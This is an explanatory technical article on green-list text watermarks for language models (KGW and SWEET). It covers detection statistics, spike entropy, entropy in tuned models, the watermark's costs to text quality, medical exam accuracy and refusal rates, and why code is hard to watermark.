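Raising the threshold quickly reduces the expected number of false alarms, but it also moves the test further into the tail, where the normal approximation is least accurate. The table shows the expected number among a billion unmarked texts of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.25 and no repeats.

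| Threshold | Normal approximation | Exact binomial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z above 4 | 32,000 | 62,000 |
| z above 5 | 290 | 1,100 |
| z above 6 | 1 | 9 |

Choosing a p-value first and calculating the required number of green tokens from the binomial distribution is therefore safer. The Bonferroni correction, a common method, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among a million texts below 1%, the detector can flag a text only if its p-value is below 10⁻⁸. At 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, this requires at least 87 green tokens, compared with 75 for a z-score above 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest the same correction for detectors that try several keys on one text. With 12 keys, it raises a z-score threshold of 4 to about 4.55.

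Such low false positive rates are hard to confirm by experiment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported no false positives in their results tables at a threshold of 4, but each run had only about 500 texts. At a true rate of 3 in 100,000, a run of that size would produce 0.016 false positives on average. Finding none in 500 texts is also compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%, so the evidence for the low rate comes mainly from the mathematics.

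The false positive rate is an average over all possible keys, but an operator may use the same key for years. If a standard software licence or legal disclaimer happens to contain many green tokens under that key, the detector will flag every copy of it. False alarms may therefore come in clusters, even if the detector removes repeats within each document. An operator could reduce this risk by testing a new key on common boilerplate before using it.

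The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens to the people whose texts the detector flags. In their reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a false accusation in a classroom is serious, while catching a real case does little for a student's education. A spam filter that uses the watermark as one signal among several can tolerate a higher rate.

A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate only slightly if the watermark is strong. In the original experiments with γ = 0.25, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduced the share of marked texts detected from 99.4% to 98.8% when δ was 2. When δ was 1, the share fell from 73% to 48%.

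## How does entropy determine how much text is needed?

The z-score of a watermarked text depends on its length and on how often the model had a real choice. Let g be the average share of green tokens in the marked text. A text of T tokens then has about gT green ones, and the usual formula becomes

z = (gT − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (g − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ)).

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, but the standard deviation grows only with √T. If g is even slightly above γ, a long enough text will therefore reach any threshold. Setting z to 4 and solving for T gives

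T = 16γ(1 − γ) / (g − γ)²,

which is 4 / (g − 0.5)² when γ = 0.5. A text with 80% green tokens needs about 45 tokens, one with 60% needs 400, and one with 52% needs 10,000. Halving the surplus quadruples the length. With an even split, no text shorter than 16 tokens can reach 4, even if every token is green.

The expected z-score at these lengths is 4, so about half of such texts will score below 4. Detecting 95% of watermarked texts takes roughly twice as much text, or about 80, 790 and 20,000 tokens.

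The table applies the formula to the shares of green tokens that the soft rule produces with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, assuming the most likely token has the same probability at every position.

| Probability of the favourite | Average green share | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No favourite | 0.88 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 215 |
| 0.99 | 0.518 | 13,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.502 | 1.2 million |

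A favourite with a probability of 0.5 hardly matters, but one with 0.99 makes detection hopeless for anything shorter than a long report.

Real text mixes free positions, where no token is favoured, with forced ones, where the model is certain of the token. If a share q of the positions is free and the rest are forced, the green share is 0.5 + 0.38q and the required length is about 28/q². That is about 110 tokens if half of the positions are free, and about 2,800 if a tenth are. Those 2,800 tokens include 280 free ones, ten times as many as the detector would need if there were no forced tokens, because forced tokens add to the standard deviation without contributing any surplus. SWEET tries to avoid needing this extra text by leaving the forced tokens out of the count.

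### Why Shannon entropy isn't quite the right measure

A watermark can raise the chance of a green token by different amounts at two positions with the same Shannon entropy. Suppose that at one position, two tokens are equally likely, and at another, one token has a probability of 0.9 and 40 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Both positions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the chance of a green token is 0.69 at the first and 0.64 at the second. To reach an expected z-score of 4, a text needs about 110 tokens if every position is like the first and about 215 if every position is like the second.

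The long list of unlikely alternatives raises the Shannon entropy, but the favourite still wins most of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted a measure that responds to such a "spike" of probability on one or a few tokens, and they defined spike entropy as

S(p, z) = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + zpₖ).

The constant z is called the modulus and is unrelated to the z-score. When z is large, each token with a probability well above 1/z adds about 1/z to the sum, and each token with a probability well below 1/z adds very little. Spike entropy is therefore a softened count of the tokens more likely than 1/z. Its minimum is 1/(1 + z), when one token has all the probability. Its maximum is N/(N + z), when all N tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and this is practically 1 for a real vocabulary.

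In the example, these settings give a modulus of 0.76. The spike entropy is then 0.72 for the position with two equally likely tokens and 0.63 for the position with one favourite and 40 alternatives, so it ranks the two positions correctly.

### A lower bound on the number of green tokens

Spike entropy also makes the mathematics work. Write α for e^δ, the factor by which the bias multiplies the odds of a green token, and set the modulus to

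z = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ).

The theorem concerns text that the model writes by ordinary sampling, with a random green list at each position. If the average spike entropy over the T positions is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens G satisfies

E[G] ≥ T × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × S*.

The fraction in the middle is the chance of a green token when the probability is spread evenly. It is 0.88 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The theorem therefore scales down the highest possible green share by the spike entropy.

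The proof considers one token k at a time:

1. Suppose token k is green. The bias raises its probability from pₖ to αpₖ divided by the new total, which depends on which other tokens are green.
2. Average this over all the possible lists that include k. By Jensen's inequality, the average is at least what one would get if the other tokens shared their probability equally. That value is at least α / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × pₖ / (1 + zpₖ).
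3. Multiply by γ, the chance that k is green in the first place, and add up the results for all tokens. The sum of the terms pₖ / (1 + zpₖ) is the spike entropy.

Summing over the positions then gives the bound for a whole text. By the same theorem, the variance of G is at most Tb(1 − b), where b is the lower bound on the green share. When γ is at least 0.5, the simpler bound Tγ(1 − γ) also holds.

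What happens when the model is certain? The spike entropy is then 1/(1 + z). Substituting the modulus gives

1 + z = α / (1 + (α − 1)γ),

so the bound for a single token is

γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × (1 + (α − 1)γ) / α = γ.

A forced token is green with probability γ, the same rate as in unmarked text, so it adds no signal, however large δ is. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the spike entropy of a certain token is 0.568. This is the minimum, so a reported value of 0.6 is close to the bottom of the range, although it might look like the middle of a scale from 0 to 1.

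The bound underestimates the green share, especially when entropy is low. For a favourite with a probability of 0.9 and very many alternatives, it gives a green share of 0.558, while the true figure is 0.636. Using the bound in the length formula would give nearly 1,200 tokens instead of 215. Most of the gap comes from cases in which the favourite is red. The green alternatives then gain much more than they would under the proof's assumption that the other tokens are evenly spread. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in their experiments that the bound was quite tight for small values of δ but too low for larger ones.

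Other kinds of watermark also need much more text when entropy is low. *TextSeal* (2026) describes one that steers the random draw of each token. On unmarked text of T tokens, its detection score has mean T and variance T. The watermark raises the expected score by at least 0.645 times the text's total Shannon entropy (the ordinary kind). If the entropy averages h nats per token, about 38/h² tokens are enough to put the expected score 4 standard deviations above the mean for unmarked text. That is 38 tokens at 1 nat per token and 3,800 at 0.1.

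### 200 tokens of news

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their theorem on OPT-1.3B, a base model, which means that nobody had trained it further to follow instructions. They gave it the beginnings of news-like web texts and had it write about 200 more tokens of each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average spike entropy of roughly 500 texts was 0.807. The theorem then promises at least

200 × 0.881 × 0.807 ≈ 142.2

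green tokens per text on average, and the observed mean was 159.5. Part of the difference comes from the caution of the bound. The temperature of 0.7 may also have contributed, because it raises the effective bias to 2.9 if the program adds the bias first.

A text needs just over 128 green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. The theorem's mean of 142.2 is about 2.2 standard deviations above that, so the detector should catch at least 98.6% of texts with average entropy. With the observed mean of 159.5, it should miss about 5 texts in 10 million. It actually caught 98.4%, missing 8 of 507.

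The 98.6% and 98.4% figures agree mostly by luck, because the first is for a text of average entropy and the second is for texts whose entropy varies widely. That variation explains the misses. The detector caught all 375 texts outside the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, so every miss was in that quarter, where the miss rate was about 6%.

They repeated the experiment with other settings:

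| δ | γ | Detected at z = 4 | Detected at z = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

With δ = 1, the green share can't exceed 73% on average even when all tokens are equally likely, and 200 tokens are too few to detect the watermark in about a quarter of the texts. Raising δ to 2 removes most of these misses, but raising it further to 5 helps only a little, because a red token that was thousands of times as likely as its rivals is still the most likely choice. The differences between the two values of γ are small and could be due to chance.

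Much shorter texts can be enough with beam search. With eight beams, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average z-score passed 5 after 35 tokens.

### What the detector missed

The texts that the detector missed were mostly passages that the model had memorised or that followed a template. In one, the model continued an interview with an Australian sportsman almost word for word as in the original article, with and without the watermark. The spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum, and the z-score was −1.13. The detector's result was arguably correct, since a person originally wrote the text.

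Another miss was a hockey report from a page full of dates and times in several time zones. The model changed the opponent and the score but kept the format. The text had a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of 2.40. A list of share-price targets, in which nearly every sentence had the same form, scored −2.55 without the watermark and 2.83 with it.

Low-entropy text can still get a high score. After a list of restaurants, the model wrote "Haley's, 77" over and over. The spike entropy was again 0.62, but the z-score was 11.17, probably because the repeated tokens happened to be green. A detector that counts each sequence only once would find very little evidence of a watermark in this text. The theorem is about averages over random lists, so it can't predict the score of a single text that keeps using the same few lists.

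### Do newer models leave less room?

The experiments with OPT-1.3B date from January 2023, and people now mostly use much larger models trained to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. If this training makes the models more certain of the next token, detection rates for their text would be lower than those measured in 2023.

In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In about 90% of cases, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.5. A top token at exactly 0.5 still allows a green share of 0.83, so the amount of text needed depends more on how many top tokens have probabilities near 0.99. The measurements come from financial questions and code, so they may not apply to ordinary prose.

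*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides better evidence on the effect of training. It compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, at a temperature of 1. The paper measures the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy and represents the effective number of choices per token. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The difference was greatest at the start of an answer, where it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

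Yang and colleagues also followed one publicly released model through its training, using a story-writing task. The branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example answers, and 2.17 after further training on preferences. They did not test watermarks, but the length formula gives a rough idea of how such a drop could affect the amount of text needed. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a text would need about 42 tokens for an expected z-score of 4 if every position offered four equally likely tokens, and about 110 if every position offered two. Real text mixes positions that have several likely tokens with positions that have only one, so the true lengths will differ, but an increase of this size seems plausible even for fiction.

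The branching factor also tended to fall as a text went on, in both base and tuned models. The length formula assumes a constant green share, so it may overstate how much a longer text helps. On multiple-choice questions, models trained to reason at length had even lower branching factors than ordinary instruction-tuned models at the same point in the text.

Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, tested KGW on an instruction-tuned model, Gemma-7B-instruct. The prompts asked for brainstorming, writing, summaries and answers to general questions. They used the detector to distinguish the first 100 tokens of the model's responses from human responses to the same prompts. Half of the texts were human, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With γ = 0.25 and a temperature of 1, the detector's accuracy was 58.0% at δ = 0.5, 80.6% at δ = 2, and 90.2% at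 δ = 3.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 detection rates, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of texts, with no limit on false positives. But they can be roughly converted. If the z-scores of marked and unmarked texts both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an accuracy of 80.6% means that the marked texts had an average z-score of about 1.7. At that rate, reaching an average of 4 would take more than 500 tokens, compared with about 45 for OPT-1.3B. Tuning may explain only part of this gap, because the experiments also differed in model, temperature, γ and prompts.

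The type of request matters too. In Bahri and Wieting's examples, "Where is Mount Whitney?" leaves the model little freedom, while a request for a dreamy haiku about a hiking trail leaves it a lot. When they sorted prompts by the entropy of the responses, watermark detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate for the lowest fifth than for the highest. Very short answers have too few tokens for detection. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions with answers of 5 to 10 tokens, and the average z-scores were only 0.40 and 0.26. A ten-token answer would score only 3.2 even if every token were green.

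A conventional classifier can help with low-entropy responses, because its accuracy depends much less on entropy. Bahri and Wieting trained one to recognise Gemma's writing and combined its score with the watermark's. For δ = 2, this raised the accuracy from 80.6% to 96.7%. However, the combined detector loses one of the main advantages of a watermark, a false positive rate that can be calculated from the green-list rule alone.

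*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B has less entropy than Qwen2.5-7B, so its text carries a much weaker watermark at the same temperature. Gemma needed a temperature of 1.5 to reach about the same p-value per 100 tokens as Qwen. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) covers watermarks that a model adds to existing text by rewording it. Only small models could reach the highest watermark strengths, and the Gemma-3 family was unsuitable. Low entropy may explain both results.

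All these measurements come from open models, so they don't show how much entropy the leading commercial models of 2026 have. An operator whose model has too little entropy can require longer texts or raise δ. Raising δ is easier, but the stronger bias changes more of what the model writes.

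## What does the bias cost in ordinary text?

Most studies of watermark quality start with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token, average the negative logarithms, and raise e to the power of the result:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability of the token at position t. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The average inside the exponential is the cross-entropy. When a model scores text it sampled itself at temperature 1, the expected cross-entropy equals the entropy, and a watermark can raise the cross-entropy.

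### Where the cost falls

The soft rule doesn't make the text worse when all tokens are equally likely, because it only swaps some tokens for others with the same probability. It also does no harm when one token is certain, because the bias can't change which token is chosen. Between these extremes, the bias moves probability from likely tokens to less likely ones.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Half of the time they have the same colour and the bias cancels out. If the likelier token has a probability of 0.9, the bias raises it to 0.985 when only that token is green and lowers it to 0.549 when only the other is green. The average over all lists is 0.83. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

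| Probability of the favourite | Average with the watermark | Entropy (nats) | Added cross-entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The cost peaks when the favourite is a little above 0.9. If every position were like that, perplexity would rise by about 16%.

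Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, call a watermark unbiased if every token keeps its original probability on average over the random lists. The second column shows that the soft rule fails this test. The first row passes, but under any one key the model still picks the green token 88% of the time instead of 50% when the two tokens have different colours. Perplexity doesn't reflect this change, but a reader might notice it if the two tokens began the names of different diseases.

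### A bound on the damage

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost. The soft rule multiplies the probabilities of green tokens by α = e^δ and then divides all probabilities by their new total. That total is at least 1, so a token's new probability is at most αpₖ if it is green and at most pₖ if it is red. Averaging over the lists gives

E[p̂ₖ] ≤ γαpₖ + (1 − γ)pₖ = (1 + (α − 1)γ)pₖ.

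Multiplying by −ln pₖ, which is never negative, and adding up the tokens gives

−Σₖ E[p̂ₖ] ln pₖ ≤ (1 + (α − 1)γ) × (−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

The left side is the expected cross-entropy, and the right side is the entropy times a constant factor. The paper calls both sums perplexity and omits their minus signs, so both are negative and the inequality points the wrong way. With the signs restored, the limit is correct, but it applies to the logarithm of perplexity.

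The factor is 4.19 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, which makes the bound very loose. The four words that might follow "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.2 nats, so the bound allows a cross-entropy of 5.1. A model that always wrote "that", the least likely of the four, would have a cross-entropy of only 2.5. In the two-token example where the favourite has probability 0.9, the cross-entropy grows by a factor of only 1.45.

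### Perplexity in experiments

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B on news text and used a larger model, OPT-2.7B, to compute the perplexity of the output. Stronger watermarks, measured by average z-score, generally came with higher perplexity, though eight-beam search nearly eliminated the increase. A green list containing a tenth of the vocabulary gave the best tradeoff between watermark strength and perplexity.

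Individual texts vary far more than these averages. The paper shows a watermarked and an unwatermarked continuation for each of four prompts, and the watermarked one has lower perplexity in three of the four pairs. For an article about Google, the perplexity is 4.10 with the watermark and 9.24 without it.

*SoK* (2025) reports averages for four models. KGW raised perplexity from 3.35 to 4.03 overall, about 20%. The increase was 9% for OPT and about 25% for Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon, so a result on OPT may understate the effect on other models.

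### What perplexity misses

A single wrong word can ruin an answer while barely changing its perplexity. If the scoring model gives one token a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token raises the perplexity of a 300-token answer by only about 2%. Predictable text also gets low perplexity, whether or not it is true.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested this by generating several watermarked answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. For KGW on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, selecting answers this way restored none of the quality lost to the watermark, as scored by a reward model trained to predict human preferences.

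Researchers have therefore tested watermarks on actual tasks. An early study, *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023), tried three green-list-style watermarks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20% on average in classification, about 7% in multiple-choice questions, and 5 to 15% in longer writing such as translation. *OpenStamp* (2026) cites this study as evidence that perplexity can't reliably predict such losses. The models in the 2023 study are now old, so newer results deserve more weight.

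### Medical exam questions

The most detailed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. The models, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, reasoned in writing before choosing one of four options. The table shows their accuracy under KGW with γ = 0.5. The figures in brackets are the shares of marked answers that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

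| Model | No watermark | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | Strongest δ reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.7% (65%) | 68.8% (99%) | δ = 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 69.6% (63%) | 64.5% (99%) | δ = 2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 82.2% (28%) | 80.7% (87%) | δ = 3: 80.3% (99%) |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 86.7% (41%) | 85.9% (91%) | δ = 3: 85.2% (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 90.0% (22%) | 89.6% (71%) | δ = 4: 90.4% (99%) |
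| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 74.9% (11%) | 73.4% (51%) | δ = 5: 54.9% (99%) |

With 2,000 questions, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so four of the six models show no clear loss even when the watermark is almost always detectable. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points and OpenBioLLM-70B lost 19. Size alone doesn't explain these losses, because the other two 70B models are among the four with no clear loss. Medical training doesn't explain them either, because UltraMedical, also one of the four, has it too.

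Some of the damage does not show up in accuracy. Rieff and colleagues used the weakest watermark that the detector caught 99% of the time, and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, check the written reasoning for errors. For Phi-4-14B under KGW, accuracy fell by less than a point, but the share of responses that reached the right option with at least one error in their reasoning rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. For Llama-3.1-70B, that share rose only from 8.1% to 10.0%. Across the five watermarks in the study, the errors included a nonexistent drug called "pentaprazole" (for pantoprazole) and "plutonium channels" (for potassium channels).

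A physician also annotated 650 responses without knowing which had a watermark. The physician's annotations agreed well with Gemini's on invented terms, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on real terms used wrongly, at 0.42, so the counts of misused terms are less certain.

### Refusals and truthfulness

A green list doesn't depend on meaning, so it may favour the first word of a refusal in one context and penalise it in another. Verma and colleagues measured the effect on four instruction-tuned models with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a temperature of 1. They used 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

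With the watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused 14.2% more harmless requests, while Qwen2-7B refused 7.0% fewer but gave 1.2% more unsafe responses. Truthfulness scores fell for all four models. Among three larger models, the score clearly fell for Mistral-Small-24B but changed little for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B.

The bias probably doesn't fully explain the changes in refusals. A second watermark, which leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over keys, raised Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests by 43.5%, three times as much as KGW did. With a fixed key, any watermark favors the same tokens in the same contexts, and that alone may change how a model behaves.

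Generating two to four watermarked answers and using a reward model to pick the best one largely restored truthfulness and safety, and hardly affected detection. But the comparison favours this method, because the unwatermarked model got only one attempt per prompt. Choosing the best of four would presumably have improved its answers too. The operator also has to generate several answers for each one delivered.

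### Why do some studies find no harm?

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found no significant change in the scores of Llama models on benchmarks that require written answers. It used greedy decoding with δ = 1, a very weak setting in which the watermark changes a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. The medical results for δ = 1 also show no clear loss for most models, but the detector caught only 11 to 65% of those answers.

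Studies that require a certain detection rate tend to find more harm because some models need a larger δ to reach it. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) notes that Vicuna needs a larger δ than Llama-2 for similar detection. It also found that watermarks lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems in every model tested. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that a 2024 benchmark by Tu and colleagues compared watermarks at matched strength and found that watermarked models followed instructions less well.

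The harm can also grow gradually with δ. Gemini checked Phi-4-14B's responses that chose the right option on the medical exam, and found a confidently stated error in about 12% of those without a watermark. With KGW, the rate rose from 14.2% at δ = 0.5 to 21.6% at the strongest setting. But δ explains only part of the difference between studies, since Llama-3.1-70B kept its accuracy at δ = 4 while Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points at δ = 2.

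All these measurements require comparing the same model with and without its watermark. As Desyatirikov points out, outside auditors of a commercial model don't have the unmarked version, so they can't easily check how much the watermark degrades its text.

### Can an operator mark less of the text?

Reasoning models write a long draft, usually hidden from the user, before their answer. Rieff and colleagues found that, with δ = 5, marking both the draft and the answer reduced the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-27B from 94.6% to 77.1%, while marking only the answer reduced it only to 94.1%. Marking the draft also made the total output of four such models 36 to 69% longer, because the drafts kept going back over points already settled. Marking only the answer makes detection less reliable, but for Qwen at δ = 3 the detection rate fell only from 99.0% to 97.5%.

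Another option is to apply no bias to low-entropy tokens, as SWEET does. In *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) expected this to help with medical text, where predictable tokens often carry the names of diseases. They compared SWEET with KGW on the medical model Meditron-7B and had GPT-4o rate the output, giving most weight to relevance and factual accuracy. SWEET scored higher on completing passages (0.556 against 0.540) and on summaries (0.451 against 0.419), but lower on answering questions (0.393 against 0.411). It also introduced slightly more disease names that were absent from the reference texts. Rieff and colleagues consider the study unreliable, partly because it used instruction-tuned models without their usual chat format and had no paired unmarked texts for measuring hallucinations.

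Their experiments suggest that much of the damage happens where the model has more than one plausible continuation. They started a model's response to an image-based question with a hint towards the right diagnosis, then sampled 200 continuations with and without a watermark. The hint raised accuracy by 18 points without a watermark, but KGW with δ = 3 removed about 15 of those points. This was one of only three questions, chosen by hand. But when a model gives two diagnoses similar probabilities, the next token has high entropy, so an entropy threshold would still let the watermark bias it.

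## Why does the scheme fail on code, and how does an entropy threshold help?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected the soft rule to cope with forced tokens as long as the surrounding passage has enough entropy. This works for a news article, where an odd word does little harm and the detector has hundreds of tokens to count. A programming exercise is harder to watermark because one wrong token can stop the program from working, and the whole answer may be only a few dozen tokens long.

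According to Lee and colleagues, a bias strong enough to make the watermark detectable also breaks programs, but weakening it enough to keep them working leaves too little evidence for detection. Yu, Liu and Li (2026) start from the same dilemma in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, their paper on newer code models.

### A strong bias breaks programs

Lee and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Problem 4 asks for the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. After `return`, the model's most likely token was `sum`, which the human-written solution also uses, and the second most likely was `mean`. KGW happened to put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean`, which wasn't defined in the program. Lee and colleagues call this a syntax error, but an undefined name normally causes an error only when the line runs,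 so a syntax check might miss this kind of damage.

Small risks also add up. Suppose a program contains 50 forced tokens, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 each time, and any slip is fatal. Without a watermark, the chance of an intact program is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Now add a watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and suppose that half of the right tokens are red. The probability of the right token falls to 0.959 when it is red and rises to 0.994 when it is green, if the alternatives are evenly split between the lists. The chance of an intact program is then

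0.959²⁵ × 0.994²⁵ ≈ 0.31.

The watermark has halved the number of working programs, although it rarely changes any particular token. The table shows the same calculation for other values of δ.

| δ | Right token is red | Right token is green | Intact programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.959 | 0.994 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.995 | 7% |

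The gain on green tokens can't make up for the loss on red ones, because a probability of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01.

These figures are for a temperature of 1. Lee and colleagues sampled from StarCoder, the open code model in most of their experiments, at a temperature of 0.2, where the watermark damages a different kind of token. A token with a probability of 0.99 is fairly safe at this temperature, because its lead over any green alternative is much larger than δ. The tokens at risk are those with a likely alternative, as with `sum` and `mean`.

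Suppose a program has ten places where the right token has a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.2 and without a watermark, the model picks the right token 99.9% of the time, so it gets all ten right in 99% of programs. With a δ of 2, added before the temperature is applied, as in the Hugging Face library, the wrong token becomes more likely than the right one whenever the wrong one is green and the right one is red. This happens in a quarter of the places, where the model picks the right token only 4% of the time. As a result, it gets all ten right in about 6% of programs. Adding δ after the temperature is applied would raise that to about 98%.

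So at low temperatures an operator has to protect more than the nearly certain tokens. A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.5 nats, well above that of a forced token.

### A weak bias leaves too little evidence

*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the line `import numpy as np` to show what can happen at a forced token. Python programmers nearly always shorten numpy to `np`, and the entropy after `as` is only 0.048. If `np` is red and the model writes it anyway, the detector counts a red token in marked text. If the model writes something else, the code reads oddly or breaks. If `np` is green, the detector counts a green token that a human programmer would also have written. None of these outcomes gives useful evidence of a watermark.

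When most tokens are like this, a detector can easily misclassify marked text as human-written, as *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) notes. Long texts can make up for this, but short functions can't. The human-written solutions in the three main benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used averaged 57 tokens.

With γ = 0.5, a 57-token function needs 44 green tokens to exceed a z-score of 4. When δ is 2, free positions are green 88% of the time and forced ones 50%. About 70% of the positions would have to be free for an average function to reach the threshold, far more than one would expect in code. The table gives the same calculation for longer programs, using the average lengths that Lee and colleagues report. The last column uses a z-score of 1.64, which corresponds to the 5% false positive rate in their experiments.

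| Type of code | Tokens | Free positions needed for z = 4 | Free positions needed for z = 1.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 57 | 70% | 29% |
| C++ functions | 100 | 53% | 22% |
| Whole Python classes | 352 | 28% | 12% |

These are the shares at which the average score equals the threshold, so the detector would still miss about half of the programs.

Better models may make the problem worse. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested watermarks that don't use green lists on rewritten code. Larger models produced more code that worked, but their watermarks were harder to detect.

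Lee and colleagues illustrate a solution with a made-up function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit `t`. The unmarked version goes through the list and returns `False` if `elem >= t`. A strong watermark changes `return False` to `break`, so the function can never return `False`. A weak watermark changes nothing and is undetectable. But some choices in the code don't affect the result, such as calling the variable `k` instead of `elem`, or writing `t <= k` instead of `k >= t`. A watermark that biased only such choices could be harmless and detectable.

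### What SWEET does

SWEET uses entropy to guess where these choices are. It doesn't analyse the program or know the rules of the language. When the model writes, each step goes like this:

1. The model reads the prompt and the code so far and computes the logits for the next token.
2. The program turns the logits into probabilities and computes their Shannon entropy H.
3. If H is above the threshold τ, the program hashes the previous token, splits the vocabulary into green and red lists, and adds δ to the green logits, as in KGW.
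4. If H is at or below τ, the program leaves the logits alone.
5. The program samples the next token.

The detector starts with a finished piece of code:

1. It runs the language model over the prompt and the code to recompute the entropy at every position.
2. It ignores every token at a position where H is at or below τ.
3. For each remaining token, it rebuilds the green list from the previous token and checks the colour.
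4. It computes the z-score from the remaining tokens only.

If T_h is the number of tokens above the threshold and G_h is the number of green ones among them, the score is

z = (G_h − γT_h) / √(T_h γ(1 − γ)).

This is KGW's formula applied to fewer tokens. A token below the threshold still serves as the context for the next one, so the lists are the same as in KGW. SWEET would be identical to KGW if τ were just below zero, and it would mark nothing if τ were very large.

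Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model then picks, so the detector can recover the entropy from the finished text. To do this, it needs the model and ideally the original prompt.

### Protecting the program and clearing the count

The entropy threshold protects the program by leaving low-entropy positions unwatermarked, and it makes the watermark easier to detect by ignoring those positions when testing for it.

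In the program with 50 forced tokens, SWEET leaves their probabilities at 0.99, which raises the chance of an intact program from 31% back to 61%. The chance can't go higher because the model still makes its own mistakes. The benefit also depends on τ being high enough. A threshold of 0.3 nats would protect none of the ten choices between tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while a threshold of 0.6 would protect all ten.

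To see the effect on detection, take a marked program of 60 tokens with γ = 0.5. Suppose 45 tokens are forced and green half of the time, and the other 15 are free and green 85% of the time. The expected number of green tokens is 22.5 + 12.75 = 35.25, compared with 30 by chance. Counting everything gives

z = 5.25 / √(60 × 0.25) = 5.25 / 3.87 ≈ 1.36.

Counting only the free tokens gives 12.75 green ones, compared with 7.5 by chance:

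z = 5.25 / √(15 × 0.25) = 5.25 / 1.94 ≈ 2.71.

The surplus of 5.25 green tokens is the same in both cases because the forced tokens add nothing to it. They do add random variation, so removing three quarters of the tokens halves the standard deviation, which doubles the score.

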